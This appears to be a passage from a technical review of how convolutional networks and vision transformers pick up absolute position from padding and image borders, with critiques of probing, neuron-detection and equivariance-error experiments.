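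Murase, Suganuma and Okatani (2020), in *How Can CNNs Use Image Position for Segmentation?*, raised the second problem about a related experiment. Islam and colleagues had trained VGG16 for segmentation with and without padding. Its overlap with the correct labels was 23.1% with padding and 12.3% without, which they took as further evidence that such tasks rely on position from the padding. But removing the padding also shrinks VGG16's last map from 7 × 7 cells to a single cell, and a network with so little spatial detail would segment badly whether or not it used position. The shrinkage also weakens the read-out comparison, because the last block was the best single source of position and has almost no spatial detail without padding.

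Murase and colleagues proposed comparing zero padding with reflected padding, which also keeps the maps at full size. They trained U-Net, a standard network for medical images, to segment chest X-rays and heart scans. Position should help here because organs appear in roughly the same place in every patient. On the X-rays, using the same mask for every image scored 0.81 on a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.97 for U-Net. But the two kinds of padding gave the same accuracy on clean images. Zero padding helped only when the researchers added noise to the X-rays, and giving the network explicit coordinates removed the difference. So a network can have access to position but make little use of it until the image becomes unreliable.

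Islam and colleagues argue in their 2021 follow-up that zero padding improves segmentation, but their results point the same way. A strong segmentation network scored 74.0% on street scenes with zero padding, 73.9% with reflected padding and 69.1% with none, so almost all of the loss from removing the padding must have a cause other than the lack of zeros. The zeros may help a little near the border, where the scores for the outermost 5% of the image were 72.6%, 71.9% and 63.7%, respectively.

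The follow-up also repeated the read-out test with different kinds of padding. For each kind, Islam and colleagues trained a separate five-layer network from scratch on a small version of ImageNet and kept the same padding during the test. This avoids testing filters under conditions they were not trained for. The probe read only the last convolutional layer, so the scores are lower than those for VGG16.

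| Padding | Horizontal ramp | Central peak |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.406 | 0.591 |
| Zeros, with outputs near the border scaled up | 0.424 | 0.604 |
| Circular | 0.296 | 0.455 |
| Replicated | 0.218 | 0.396 |
| Reflected | 0.212 | 0.409 |
| None | 0.204 | 0.429 |

The comparison between zero and reflected padding is the most informative, because the maps are the same size. For the ramp, zero padding nearly doubled the correlation obtained with reflected padding. Scaling up the outputs near the border to compensate for the missing pixels didn't reduce the position information.

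The remaining correlations of 0.2 to 0.3 are harder to interpret. A network with circular padding has no frame, so its correlation of 0.296 must come from the photographs. Islam and colleagues suggest that the network detects the seam where the left and right edges of the photograph meet, since the two sides rarely match. Photographers also tend to put the main object in the middle, which could contribute, particularly for the central peak.

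The comparison of padding types reports results only for photographs. Plain images would have helped here, because without zero padding they stay uniform and give the probe no position information. But they can't reveal border cues that appear only when an image has content, such as the seam. Noise images keep these cues and have no typical layout, so it makes sense to use both plain and noise images.

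Another way to alter the border signal is to keep the padding but make it irregular. *Random Padding Data Augmentation* (2023) did this in a network's first layers, repeated the read-out test, and found that position was much harder to extract than from a network with ordinary padding.

### Whether position survives pooling

All these probes take as input maps that still have a spatial layout. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a network's channel means can also reveal where an object is.

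They placed a 32 × 32 pixel photograph in one cell of a black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to name the cell. In this network, which they called GAPNet, the last convolutional layer has one channel per location, and global average pooling turns each channel directly into the score for its location. A second network, PermuteNet, shuffles the pooled values before a final linear layer. The shuffle has to keep changing, since the linear layer could simply learn a fixed new order. They also trained both networks to recognize which of ten kinds of object the photograph showed. These are the results with zero padding:

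| Grid | Location, GAPNet | Location, PermuteNet | Object, GAPNet | Object, PermuteNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 100% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 73.6% |
| 5 × 5 | 100% | 37.8% | 82.4% | 72.2% |
| 7 × 7 | 100% | 21.4% | 82.1% | 69.9% |

GAPNet's perfect scores show that averaging over positions doesn't necessarily remove position information. They don't show that ordinary classifiers retain it, because the researchers trained GAPNet to output location. GAPNet also scored 100% with reflected and replicated padding, which left little readable position information in the networks that Islam and colleagues had trained to classify objects. Training a network to output location can therefore lead it to detect the border in ways that it would otherwise hardly use.

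Islam and colleagues also conclude from PermuteNet that the encoding of position depends on the order of the channels, while that of object identity largely does not. The claim about position is almost true by definition. After pooling, an image is represented by a list of numbers, one per channel, so shuffling them destroys any code that relies on which channel has which value, whether it encodes cats or the top-left corner.

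The second half rests on an uneven comparison. PermuteNet trained with the shuffle in place, so it could learn a code that the shuffle doesn't affect, such as the sum S of all pooled values. A linear layer can pick among several answers using S alone. If three answers have the scores 0, S − 1 and 2S − 3, the first is highest when S is below 1, the second when S is between 1 and 2, and the third when S is above 2. As the grid grew, the number of locations rose from 9 to 49 while the number of object classes stayed at ten, and encoding 49 answers in one number is much harder than encoding ten.

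On the 3 × 3 grid, where the two tasks have nearly the same number of possible answers, PermuteNet kept 79% of GAPNet's accuracy for location and 89% for objects. Even this modest gap may be due to training length, since the networks trained for 20 epochs on location and 100 on objects. The experiment gives little reason to think that networks store position and object identity in fundamentally different ways.

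### Pooled features of ordinary networks

The supplement to the pooling study contains a more relevant experiment. Islam and colleagues froze two ResNet-18 networks, one trained to classify ImageNet and one trained for segmentation, and fed them the same black grids. They then trained a 1 × 1 convolution on the last feature map, followed by global average pooling, to name the location. Both steps are linear, so their order doesn't matter:

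mean over p of (W z[p] + b) = W · (mean over p of z[p]) + b,

where z[p] is the list of channel values at position p, and W and b are the probe's weights and constants. The result is the same as from a linear probe on the pooled features. This probe could decode location from both networks, and it failed when the researchers shuffled the channels.

This is good evidence that border effects survive pooling in networks not trained to report location. The grid happens to exclude the main alternative, that the strides sample the photograph differently in different cells, because each cell is 32 pixels wide, which is also the product of ResNet-18's strides. Without borders, the pooled features would therefore be identical for every cell.

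Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis got a different result in *Benefit of Structured Representations* (November 2026). Their study is mainly about rotation, but an appendix reports linear probes for position and object class in four frozen networks based on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional classifier. Position information was lost after global average pooling in all four, while object class became easier to read.

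Several differences in design could account for the disagreement, and the most important may be what the probes had to predict. The appendix describes this target only as spatial position. If the target was a cell's location in its map, pooling must remove that information, because all cells of an image share the same pooled features. The ResNet-18 probe had to predict where an object lies in the image, which is a property of the whole image, so the pooled features can still encode it.

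The two experiments also use different criteria for success. Hölzl and colleagues report how performance changes after pooling, and a probe can lose a great deal and still do better than guessing. They add that two of the four networks preserved position less well than the others, which suggests that not every network lost all position information. The ResNet-18 experiment compared the pooled features with a shuffled version of the same features, so even a weak signal would count.

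The images and networks could also matter. When a small photograph sits on a black background, location is the most obvious difference between two inputs. In ordinary photographs, differences in content could easily hide a slight effect of the border on the channel means. The black grids are also 96, 160 or 224 pixels wide, and ResNet-18 applies its padding unevenly at all these sizes. ConvNeXt shrinks its maps with unpadded filters as wide as their stride, so it doesn't have this asymmetry at 224 pixels. However, the standard ConvNeXt pads the inputs to its 7 × 7 filters with zeros, so information about position can still enter the network, although Hölzl and colleagues call their networks translation equivariant.

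On this evidence, an analyst can't assume that channel means contain no information about position, but there is no reliable estimate of how much they contain for ordinary photographs. Running both kinds of probe on the same frozen network and the same photographs would test this directly.

### What a convincing position probe needs

The probe must not have any padding. The padded probes of Islam and colleagues could read position even from raw pixels, so a padded probe could detect position information that the network does not encode.

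Probing an untrained network with the same architecture and padding shows how much position information the probe can read before the network learns anything. If the trained network scores no higher, the architecture accounts for the result. Most of the studies above omit this control, even though it takes little compute.

On plain or noise images, a probe cannot use typical layouts to predict position. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) tested vision transformers on noise, textures and microscope images of materials that look the same throughout. They fitted a linear probe to about 2.5% of an image's patches and scored it on the rest using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average position, and negative for worse ones.

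| Network | Training | R², microscope images | R², noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (small) | Without labels | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| DINOv3 (small) | Without labels | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| ViT | With labels | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| DeiT | With labels | 0.21 | 0.01 |

It is reassuring that the test can fail. If every network scored above 0.8 on noise, one would suspect the probe.

Neighbouring patches often have similar features, so a probe could learn what a few places look like and interpolate between them. It is therefore safer to test the probe on whole regions that it didn't train on than on scattered patches. Pawlowsky and colleagues held out horizontal and vertical strips, and this made no significant difference. The read-out test of Islam and colleagues used new images but the same coordinates in training and testing, and the black-grid experiments also trained on every location. Such tests can show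 that a network distinguishes known places, but not that its features contain a coordinate that extends to new ones.

Shifting a whole scene changes the objects' absolute positions but not their order, so it can separate the two. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained probes to read the order of objects from the image-processing parts of two vision-language models. A probe trained on both a left-shifted and a right-shifted layout could read the order, but a probe trained on only one layout did not transfer to the other, which suggests that it had relied partly on absolute position.

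A low score in one layer is weak evidence about the others. Pawlowsky and colleagues obtained their 0.07 from the final features of a vision transformer trained with labels. Mannes and colleagues could identify the exact patch almost every time from features early in a similar model. The two probes had different tasks, but the results differ enough to make testing only one layer risky.

Scores should also be broken down by distance from the border, because an average over all patches can hide how unevenly position information is spread. Mannes and colleagues tested four transformers whose position signal encodes only the offsets between patches. After four blocks, probes found the correct row or column for 95% to 100% of patches at the edge of the image, but for only 14% to 56% of those inside, where guessing would give 7%. Accuracy at the edge was still 72% to 91% when the researchers cut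 off attention to the extra tokens that don't represent any part of the image. These networks have no zero padding, yet their absolute position information still comes from the edge.

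## Finding the units that carry position and their effect on the output

A probe can show that a layer encodes absolute position, but it usually combines all the layer's channels, so it doesn't show which of them carry the information. The easiest way to find them is to feed the network an empty image and look at the feature maps. Comparing each unit's activations at the border and in the centre takes more work but gives a list of units. To learn whether these units affect the output, an analyst has to change them, or move an object across the image, and measure the result.

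### Zero-input maps

An all-zero image is the same at every position, so any spatial variation in a feature map must come from the architecture and the weights. A single pass through the network produces the maps for all layers.

Alsallakh and colleagues did this with the traffic-light detector mentioned earlier, which is built on the small image classifier MobileNet, and averaged the maps in each layer. The first layer's average was constant, because an image of zeros is identical to the zero padding around it. The second layer's average had a one-pixel rim that was darker than the interior on the left and brighter on the other three sides. The rim thickened in later layers and became several parallel lines along each border. From the eighth layer on, the lines spread inward.

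The sides differ because each one cuts off a different part of the filter. Suppose a layer receives the same value c everywhere and has a 3 × 3 filter whose weights add up to S, with those in the left column adding up to L. If b is the constant that the layer adds, the outputs before rectification are

interior: cS + b

left border: c(S − L) + b.

The left rim therefore differs from the interior by −cL, while the right rim depends on the right column, so the two rims differ when the filter's columns are unequal.

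The zeros have to go in after preprocessing, because preprocessing often subtracts an average colour, and a black photograph then doesn't reach the first layer as zeros. A constant input other than zero also shows what the first layer does at the border. Neither a zero input nor another constant reveals anything if the padding copies values from the map. For a version of the detector with mirror padding, Alsallakh and colleagues instead averaged the maps over 30 random images and found the averages largely uniform.

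The method also works on vision transformers. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Vision Transformers*, fed zeros to DINOv2 and saw patterns similar to those in its features for photographs. A DINOv2 trained without a position signal didn't produce them. They describe a transformer's output as a sum of three parts:

output ≈ f(content) + g(position) + h(content, position).

A zero-input map mainly shows g. It can miss a unit that responds to dogs only on the left of the image, because that dependence belongs to h. Yang and colleagues separate content from position in a real photograph by taking many random crops of it. They attribute what moves with the objects to content, and what stays fixed in the crop's frame to position.

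Zero-input maps can also falsely suggest that a network's features carry position. Pawlowsky and colleagues retrained DINOv2 with a position signal designed to keep position from leaking into its features, yet a zero input still produced clear bars. Adding random noise to the distances between patches that this signal uses made the bars fade, and an image of noise produced no visible structure. The team suspects that the bars came from small rounding errors that accumulated from layer to layer. Repeating the test with noise is therefore a useful check, as it is for probes.

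### Dataset-mean maps

Averaging a channel's map over many real images shows how the channel usually behaves, but the average also reflects how people take photographs. Alsallakh and colleagues averaged the maps of two filters in the detector's 11th layer over a test set of road scenes. One filter responded mainly in the top half of the image, and the other mainly to the street. Both averages also contained straight lines that matched nothing in the scenes.

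The zero-input maps had similar lines, so the architecture and weights are enough to produce them. The preference for the top half could just reflect where certain things appear in road scenes. Comparing the two kinds of map is more informative than looking at either alone, but a pattern found only in the dataset mean could still be a position effect that appears only when the input has content.

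Another option is to average over images that have no typical layout. When Pawlowsky and colleagues probed the channels of DINOv2 one at a time on their microscope images, a few showed nearly the same diagonal or radial gradient whatever the image, including on a satellite photograph.

These channels are easy to find, but setting the four most positional ones to zero lowered the R² of a probe on all the channels only from 0.86 to 0.84. Other channels evidently carry much of the same information less conspicuously, so a list of the most positional units is not a complete list of the units that carry position.

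### Padding-aware neurons

In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) developed an automatic test for convolutional filters that respond distinctively to padding, which they call padding-aware neurons. The test runs a batch of photographs through the network and sorts each filter's activations into five samples: the top row, the bottom row, the left column, the right column and the centre, which includes all remaining positions.

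The first stage compares each border sample with the centre sample using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic. For any threshold, some share of each sample lies at or below it. The KS statistic is the largest difference between the two shares over all thresholds. It is 0 if the samples have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap.

A high value isn't enough to identify a padding detector, because an ordinary edge detector will also respond differently at the border and in the centre. Every window at the border contains an edge where the image meets the zeros, while most windows in the centre contain no edge.

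The second stage removes this difference by truncating the centre sample. It keeps only the k highest or the k lowest centre values, where k is the size of the border sample, and tests whether the border values are even more extreme. The assumption is that the centre contains at least as many edges as one border does. If so, an edge detector's truncated sample consists of its responses to edges in the image, which should resemble its responses at the border.

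For example, a 6 × 6 map has six cells in its top row and 16 in its centre. Suppose that six of the centre cells lie on edges:

| Filter | Top row | Centre | KS, whole centre | KS, six highest centre values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 3 in all six cells | 3 in six cells, 0 in ten | 0.625 | 0 |
| Padding detector | 5 in all six cells | 3 in six cells, 0 in ten | 1 | 1 |

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues count a filter as padding-aware if it exceeds a threshold of 0.5 in both stages. One ResNet-50 filter scored 0.53 at the top border in the first stage and 0 in the second, so they classified it as an ordinary edge detector. They applied the test to all filters larger than 1 × 1 in three networks trained on ImageNet:

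| Network | Padding-aware filters | Share of filters tested |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81 | 2.0% |
| MobileNetV3 | 138 | 2.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 58 | 1.7% |

These counts are rough. With a threshold of 0.4, ResNet-50's count rises from 81 to 193. The paper's breakdown of MobileNetV3's filters by border also adds up to 193 instead of 138, so one of the numbers may be in the wrong place. Of ResNet-50's 81 filters, 38 are in the last two layers tested, where the assumption about edges is weakest. At the usual input size, the maps in those layers have only 7 × 7 cells, which leaves 25 in the centre for each image.

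About three quarters of the filters respond to a single border, most often the bottom one. Photographs also tend to have ground at the bottom, so scene content might explain some of these detections. Switching the padding from zeros to reflected values can test this, because it leaves the photographs unchanged. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues made this switch for a filter with unusually low activations on all four borders and for one with high activations on the left and right. The difference between border and centre disappeared in both.

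### Units that the border test misses

The test is designed for filters whose own windows include padding, but a unit can also receive information about the border from earlier layers. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues describe a ResNet-50 filter that responds most distinctively in the second row of its map, where its 3 × 3 window no longer reaches the padding. The filter stops doing this under reflected padding, so its signal must come from an earlier layer's response to zero padding.

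The filter scored 0.66 in the first stage but 0 in the second. The second row belongs to the centre sample, so the truncated sample was full of the responses that the test should have detected. Comparing each row and column separately with the middle of the map would avoid this. The test also skips 1 × 1 filters, which never overlap padding but can pass on position information from earlier layers. The 2% share is therefore not an estimate of how much of the network carries position.

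A cruder comparison is to repeat an analysis using only central cells. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) did this in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* with a network that predicts the activity of neurons in the mouse visual system. They sampled 2,000 units from each of several layers and grouped them by their responses to moving patterns. In the convolutional layers, one group responded strongly to every pattern in every direction, unlike any cells in the mouse retina.

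These units came from several channels, and the researchers traced them to padding at the edges of the maps. When they sampled only from the central regions, these units disappeared, and so did a rise in activity that had seemed common to different stimuli.

Bertram and colleagues nevertheless kept the border units in their main analysis because these units are part of the network's normal operation. That is reasonable for describing the whole network, but for a comparison with mouse neurons, it matters whether the network has learned an unrealistic type of detector or ordinary detectors behave oddly next to zeros. Reporting the results with and without the border units would show which is the case.

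### Changing the padding of selected filters

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested whether padding-aware filters affect the output by comparing four versions of the same trained ResNet-50 on the ImageNet validation images, without retraining any of them. For each class, they summed the probabilities that a modified version assigned to that class across all images, then divided the sum by the original version's sum.

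| Version | Filters with reflected padding | Change in class totals |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Baseline |
| Reflect | All | Largest, with no clear pattern |
| PAN-reflect | The 81 detected filters | Above 5% for 210 of 1,000 classes |
| RAND-reflect | 81 random others, spread over the same layers | Little or none for most classes |

In the PAN-reflect version, the ratios ranged from 0.91 for classes such as drums to 1.10 for cheetahs. Only one of the 111 classes that lost more than 5% was an animal, while all but five of the 99 that gained more than 5% were animals. The original network's response to padding therefore seems to count against animals and in favour of objects. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues suggest that photographers may frame animals more carefully, or that the network uses the border to memorize difficult training images, but they tested neither idea.

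The effect on predicted classes was much smaller. Among the 5,000 images whose outputs changed most, the predicted class changed in only 67 (1.3%). Both versions misclassified all 30 of the most affected images, giving the same wrong answer for each. In the random control, only about 13 images changed as much as the 5,000th most affected image did in PAN-reflect, so these filters do shift the probabilities for many images.

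The random control is a weaker comparison than it seems. The test selected the 81 filters because they respond strongly to zeros at the border, so replacing the zeros is bound to change their activations more than those of other filters. The experiment shows that these changes affect the output, but not that they affect it more than equally large changes to other filters would.

Mannes and colleagues used stricter controls in vision transformers designed to add a position signal at the input. They trained a sparse autoencoder on an early layer and selected the features most concentrated in particular rows or columns, about 20 of 3,840. Most of these features covered a single band one or two rows or columns wide, and together the bands tiled the image. Setting the selected features to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy by 14 to 19 percentage points more than zeroing random features matched for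 how often and how strongly they were active.

Moving these features' values to different patches of the same image caused the drop of 24 to 31 points mentioned earlier. Replacing them with values from the same patch of another image, which preserves the position information, caused a drop of at most 0.7 points. Both exchanges keep the features active, so the large drop must come from the wrong position information.

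Even these features don't carry all the position information. After the researchers set them to zero and added back the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, a probe could again identify the exact patch in 57% to 93% of cases, depending on the model.

A similar exchange should be possible in ResNet-50. An analyst could replace a padding-aware filter's border activations with values from the same border in another image, and then with values from the centre. If the filter mainly marks the border, only the second replacement should change the output much.

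### Ranking channels with mirrored images

Islam and colleagues, whose GAPNet experiment showed that position can survive global average pooling, also proposed a way to rank channels by how much position they encode. They mirror an image from left to right and measure how much each channel's mean changes:

score of channel j = average over images of |z_j(x) − z_j(F x)|,

where x is the image, F x is its mirror image and z_j is the mean of channel j over all positions. The idea is that mirroring keeps the objects but changes where they are.

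Researchers ranked the 2,048 channels of a network that labels every pixel in street scenes, then set some of them to zero. The table shows the overlap between the network's labels and the correct ones.

| Channels set to zero | Highest-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 100 | 71.9% | 73.4% |
| 500 | 64.7% | 70.5% |

Disabling high-ranked channels also did more damage than disabling random ones in three pedestrian detectors, although the difference was small in one of them.

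It's less certain that these channels encode position. Mirroring an image also changes the direction things face, so a detector for lines that slope upward to the right will respond differently to the mirrored image even if it ignores position. Islam and colleagues anticipated a form of this objection and repeated the ranking with mirrored filters, which gave similar results.

This check can't answer the objection, however. Let f be the original network and f′ the same network with all its filters mirrored. If padding and strides treat left and right alike, then

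f′(x) = F f(F x).

A map and its mirror image have the same mean over positions, so the channel means of f′ for x equal those of f for F x. Mirroring the filters therefore repeats the original comparison in another form, and the rankings must agree except where padding or strides are uneven.

The score is also higher for channels with large activations, because it isn't scaled. Disabling these channels could do more damage for reasons unrelated to position. Controls matched for activation size, like those of Mannes and colleagues, would help rule this out. Shifting the objects instead of mirroring them would keep their orientation the same.

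Islam and colleagues also ranked channels by whether they responded more to pedestrians on the left or on the right. Disabling the channels for one side reduced accuracy more on that side of the image. This fits the claim about position better, but the two halves of a street scene also differ in content. In these German scenes, for instance, oncoming traffic is on the left.

### One traffic light at every location

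The traffic-light detector shows how a position effect can lead to a serious error. Alsallakh and colleagues began studying it because they were puzzled that it detected a small but visible traffic light with a high score in one video frame and missed the same light in the next. The main difference between the frames was a slight vertical shift as the car moved forward.

The detector finds small objects using the 512 feature maps of its 11th convolutional layer, where the line artifacts are strong. At each of 45 × 80 locations, it calculates a score for "traffic light" and one for "background". When the researchers fed it zeros, it correctly classified every location as background, but in a band near the top of the image, the background score was higher than elsewhere and the traffic-light score was much lower.

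They then looked for road scenes with a clearly visible light inside this band. In one, the detector scored the light at 7%, far below the cutoff for reporting a detection. When they shifted the whole scene up or down so that the light left the band, the score became high.

To map how well the detector works across locations, they made a set of images, each showing the same traffic light in a different place, and recorded the detector's scores. The scores dropped sharply in the band that the zero-input test had revealed.

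Next, they replaced the zero padding with mirror padding and remade the map. The blind band disappeared, and the scores were nearly constant apart from a regular ripple, which they attribute to the fixed grid of locations where the detector checks for objects. Detection also improved near the image's edges, although the right and bottom edges remained difficult because the input size makes the padding uneven. Retraining the detector with mirror padding raised its average precision from 49.6% to 57.0% under a common standard for matching boxes.

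This is stronger evidence than the channel rankings, because the researchers changed only the object's location and measured the score used in practice. Changing the padding then showed that it caused the failure. But they changed the padding throughout the network, so the result doesn't show which of the 512 channels suppressed the score. To find out, one could restore the zero padding, replace one channel's map at a time with its map from the mirror-padded version, and see which replacements make the network detect the light again.

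## Measuring how far features fail to shift with the input

The traffic-light test showed where one detector fails, but it measured only the detector's final score. The same approach works for any layer. An analyst computes the layer's features for a shifted input, shifts the original features by the corresponding amount, and measures the difference between the two. This difference, called the layer's equivariance error, directly tests the assumption that a channel responds to the same content in the same way everywhere.

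### The equivariance error of a layer

Let f(x) be a layer's features for image x, and let T be a shift of the image by t pixels. If the strides up to that layer multiply to s, the matching shift T′ moves the features by t/s cells. The equivariance error is

E(t) = Σ_p ‖f(T x)[p] − (T′ f(x))[p]‖² / Σ_p ‖(T′ f(x))[p]‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squares over all channels. The sums include only cells p whose content is in view both before and after the shift.

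*Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) describes the numerator as one of the simplest measures of equivariance. Without the denominator, layers with larger activations would have larger errors. Imamura, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) found in *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* that a related measure varied greatly with the scale of a network's output.

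Papers also commonly compare only the content that stays in view. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), a paper on image generators, counts errors only in the region where both images are valid. *Investigating Shift Equivalence of Convolutional Neural Networks in Industrial Defect Segmentation* (2023) compares only the part of the image that the shift leaves unchanged.

An error of 0 means that the features shift exactly as they should, but there is no natural threshold above which an error counts as large. Zhang calibrates his results against the average distance between the features of two different images. This baseline also helps identify channels that have zero equivariance error only because they have the same value everywhere, whatever the image. In such a channel, the distance between the features of different images is also 0.

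It is best to calculate the error separately for each channel and shift direction before averaging. *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps* (2022) measures how much each channel changes between two grayscale crops taken one pixel apart. Channels with horizontally oriented filters were highly stable under horizontal shifts, and the reverse held for vertical shifts, a pattern that an average over all channels would hide.

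### A small case

A one-dimensional version of the bar detector uses weights −1, 1, −1, rectification, a stride of two and one zero of padding at each end. The network's input is a seven-cell crop from a row of nine cells. Moving the crop to the left shifts the content to the right within it.

```
scene                          0 1 2 0 3 0 0 0 0

                               input            output
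original (cells 3 to 9)        2 0 3 0 0 0 0    2 3 0 0
shifted by 1 (cells 2 to 8)    1 2 0 3 0 0 0    0 0 0 0
shifted by 2 (cells 1 to 7)    0 1 2 0 3 0 0    0 1 3 0
```

Shifting the input by two cells should move the output by one cell, so the 2, 3, 0 at the start of the original output should reappear one place to the right. Shifting the input by one cell should move the output by half a cell, so the expected values are the averages of neighbouring outputs. The first output cell doesn't count in either case, because its content was outside the original crop.

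| Shift | Expected output | Actual output | Equivariance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cells | –, 2, 3, 0 | 0, 1, 3, 0 | 1/13 = 0.08 |
| 1 cell | –, 2.5, 1.5, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8.5/8.5 = 1 |
| 1 cell, stride removed | –, 2, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 1/13 = 0.08 |

The error of 0.08 comes from the border. In the original crop, the cell with value 2 has a padding zero on its left. In the shifted crops it has its true neighbour, a 1, which lowers the response from 2 to 1. The stride causes the rest of the error at a shift of one cell, because the filter is then centred between the bars. Removing the stride leaves only the border error.

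### Cropping, wrapping and plain canvases

Shifting an image leaves a gap on one side, and each of the three common ways to fill it changes something other than position.

Taking two crops from a larger photograph is the most realistic way to shift an input, but it adds new content on one side and removes old content on the other. The error formula leaves out the cells that contain this content, yet the remaining cells can still have it in their receptive fields. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, note that each layer amplifies these small differences and spreads them inward, so the network loses its invariance even if it does no downsampling.

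Wrapping the image around when shifting it loses no content. If the network also uses circular padding, it has no border, so any error must come from something other than the border. Zhang used this combination for tests on small images. In a network with zero padding, however, wrapping puts a seam inside the image, and detectors may respond to it.

Chaman and Dokmanić add that circular padding can cause further artifacts in images of odd size. With a stride of two, a filter on a row of seven cells is centred on cells 1, 3, 5 and 7. Circular padding makes cells 7 and 1 neighbours, so the spacing is uneven there. The right image size therefore depends on the test. ResNet-50 uses its zero padding evenly at a width of 225 pixels, but a test with wrapping needs 224, which can be halved five times without a remainder.

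An analyst can also move an object across a plain canvas. Biscione and Bowers placed 50 × 50 pixel objects on a black 224 × 224 pixel canvas and kept them fully in view, so nothing entered or left the image. However, a photograph pasted onto a canvas has an artificial edge around it. If the canvas colour isn't zero after preprocessing, the canvas also forms an edge with the padding. Such images look unlike most training photographs, so the size of the error may be different in ordinary use.

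### Separating border effects from downsampling

ResNet-50's strides multiply to 32, so shifting the input by 32 pixels moves its last feature map by exactly one cell, and downsampling causes no error. Borders can still cause error, and *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (2021) names zero padding as the most common reason real networks aren't invariant even to such shifts.

Calculating E(t) for every shift from 1 to 64 pixels helps separate the causes of the error. At 32 and 64 pixels, the error comes mainly from boundary effects, including content that entered or left the crop. The extra error at other shifts comes from downsampling. For an earlier layer, the product of the strides up to that layer, for example 8, replaces 32.

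The split is approximate because errors from the two sources can reinforce or cancel each other. For shifts that aren't a whole number of cells, the result also depends on how the analyst interpolates the features. The analyst can check the code by testing a version of the network with circular padding, whose error under wrapped shifts of 32 pixels should be zero apart from rounding.

Zhang measured this pattern in a small VGG network with circular padding, for every possible shift of 32 × 32 pixel images. Before the first downsampling step, the features shifted perfectly with the input. After it, they did so only for shifts by multiples of two pixels, and each further downsampling step doubled the two-pixel spacing.

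*What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?* (2020) found signs of both causes in standard pretrained networks. The similarity between the features of shifted images fluctuated in a grid pattern, and no network was invariant to shifts over the whole image. Blurring before downsampling suppressed the grid but did not significantly improve invariance to large shifts. This is consistent with downsampling causing the grid and something else, such as borders, causing most of the remaining lack of invariance.

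Features can fail to shift with the input without making position easy to read. In the same study, vertical shifts changed the features more than horizontal ones did, but less consistently from image to image, and simple linear classifiers distinguished left from right better than top from bottom.

Schlesinger and colleagues tested the effect of downsampling directly, though for rotations rather than translations. Dropping values from a feature map at regular intervals raised its equivariance error by 62%, from 0.134 to 0.217. When they smoothed the map first, the error rose only to 0.153.

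An analyst can also measure border effects without shifting the input. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) studies a network that increases the resolution of images piece by piece. The paper subtracts the output for the separately processed pieces from an output computed without padding to map the errors around each border. For ResNet-50, an analyst could process a 224-pixel crop once on its own and once with 256 pixels of the surrounding photograph on each side, then compare the 49 cells that the two versions share. The 256-pixel margin is wider than the 241 pixels that a border's effect reaches, and it is a multiple of 32, so the cells line up.

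### The response to an infinitesimal shift

Tests that shift images only by whole pixels miss errors that appear when an image moves by a fraction of a pixel. Fractional shifts matter in deep layers even when the input moves by whole pixels, because a one-pixel shift of the input corresponds to only 1/32 of a cell in ResNet-50's last feature map.

*Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* measured the error for whole-pixel and fractional shifts in decibels. At 20 dB, the typical error is a tenth of the range of pixel values, and every further 20 dB divides it by ten. One of the paper's final networks reached 66.65 dB for whole-pixel shifts and 45.92 dB for fractional ones. The paper attributes the lower score for fractional shifts to the test, because shifting an image by a fraction of a pixel requires interpolation and no method is uniquely correct.

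Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoided choosing a shift size by measuring the response to an infinitesimal shift:

L f(x) = lim_{t→0} [T′₋ₜ f(Tₜ x) − f(x)] / t.

To compute the local equivariance error (LEE), researchers shift an image by a tiny amount t, calculate its features, shift the features back, and divide the difference from the original features by t. They then square the result and average it over images and outputs. A classifier's final scores have no positions, so they don't need to be shifted back.

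The main advantage of this measure is that it obeys a chain rule. If layer h comes before layer f, then

L(f∘h)(x) = (L f)(h(x)) + J_f · (L h)(x),

where J_f describes how f responds to small changes in its input. The total is the error that f adds plus the error from h after f has amplified or weakened it. For example, if h has an error of 0.2 and f triples small changes, h contributes 0.6. If f itself adds −0.5, the total is only 0.1. Gruver and colleagues compare the sizes of the contributions, here 0.6 and 0.5, which can therefore add up to more than the total.

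In tests on several pretrained networks, much of the error in convolutional networks came from downsampling and from nonlinear steps such as rectification. In vision transformers, the largest contribution came from the first step, which cuts the image into patches. ResNet-50's layers contributed almost the same shares of the error for rotation and scaling as for translation.

Gruver and colleagues conclude that the main cause is aliasing, in which a grid too coarse for a fine pattern records it as a coarser one. For instance, eight samples cannot represent a pattern with six cycles, so it looks like one with two cycles running in the opposite direction. If the sampled map then shifts, this pattern moves a third as far in the wrong direction.

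Rectification causes aliasing because cutting off negative values creates sharp corners, which contain patterns too fine for the grid to represent. This is consistent with the earlier result that rectification commutes with shifts, because that result applies to shifts by whole cells and the Lie derivative concerns much smaller ones.

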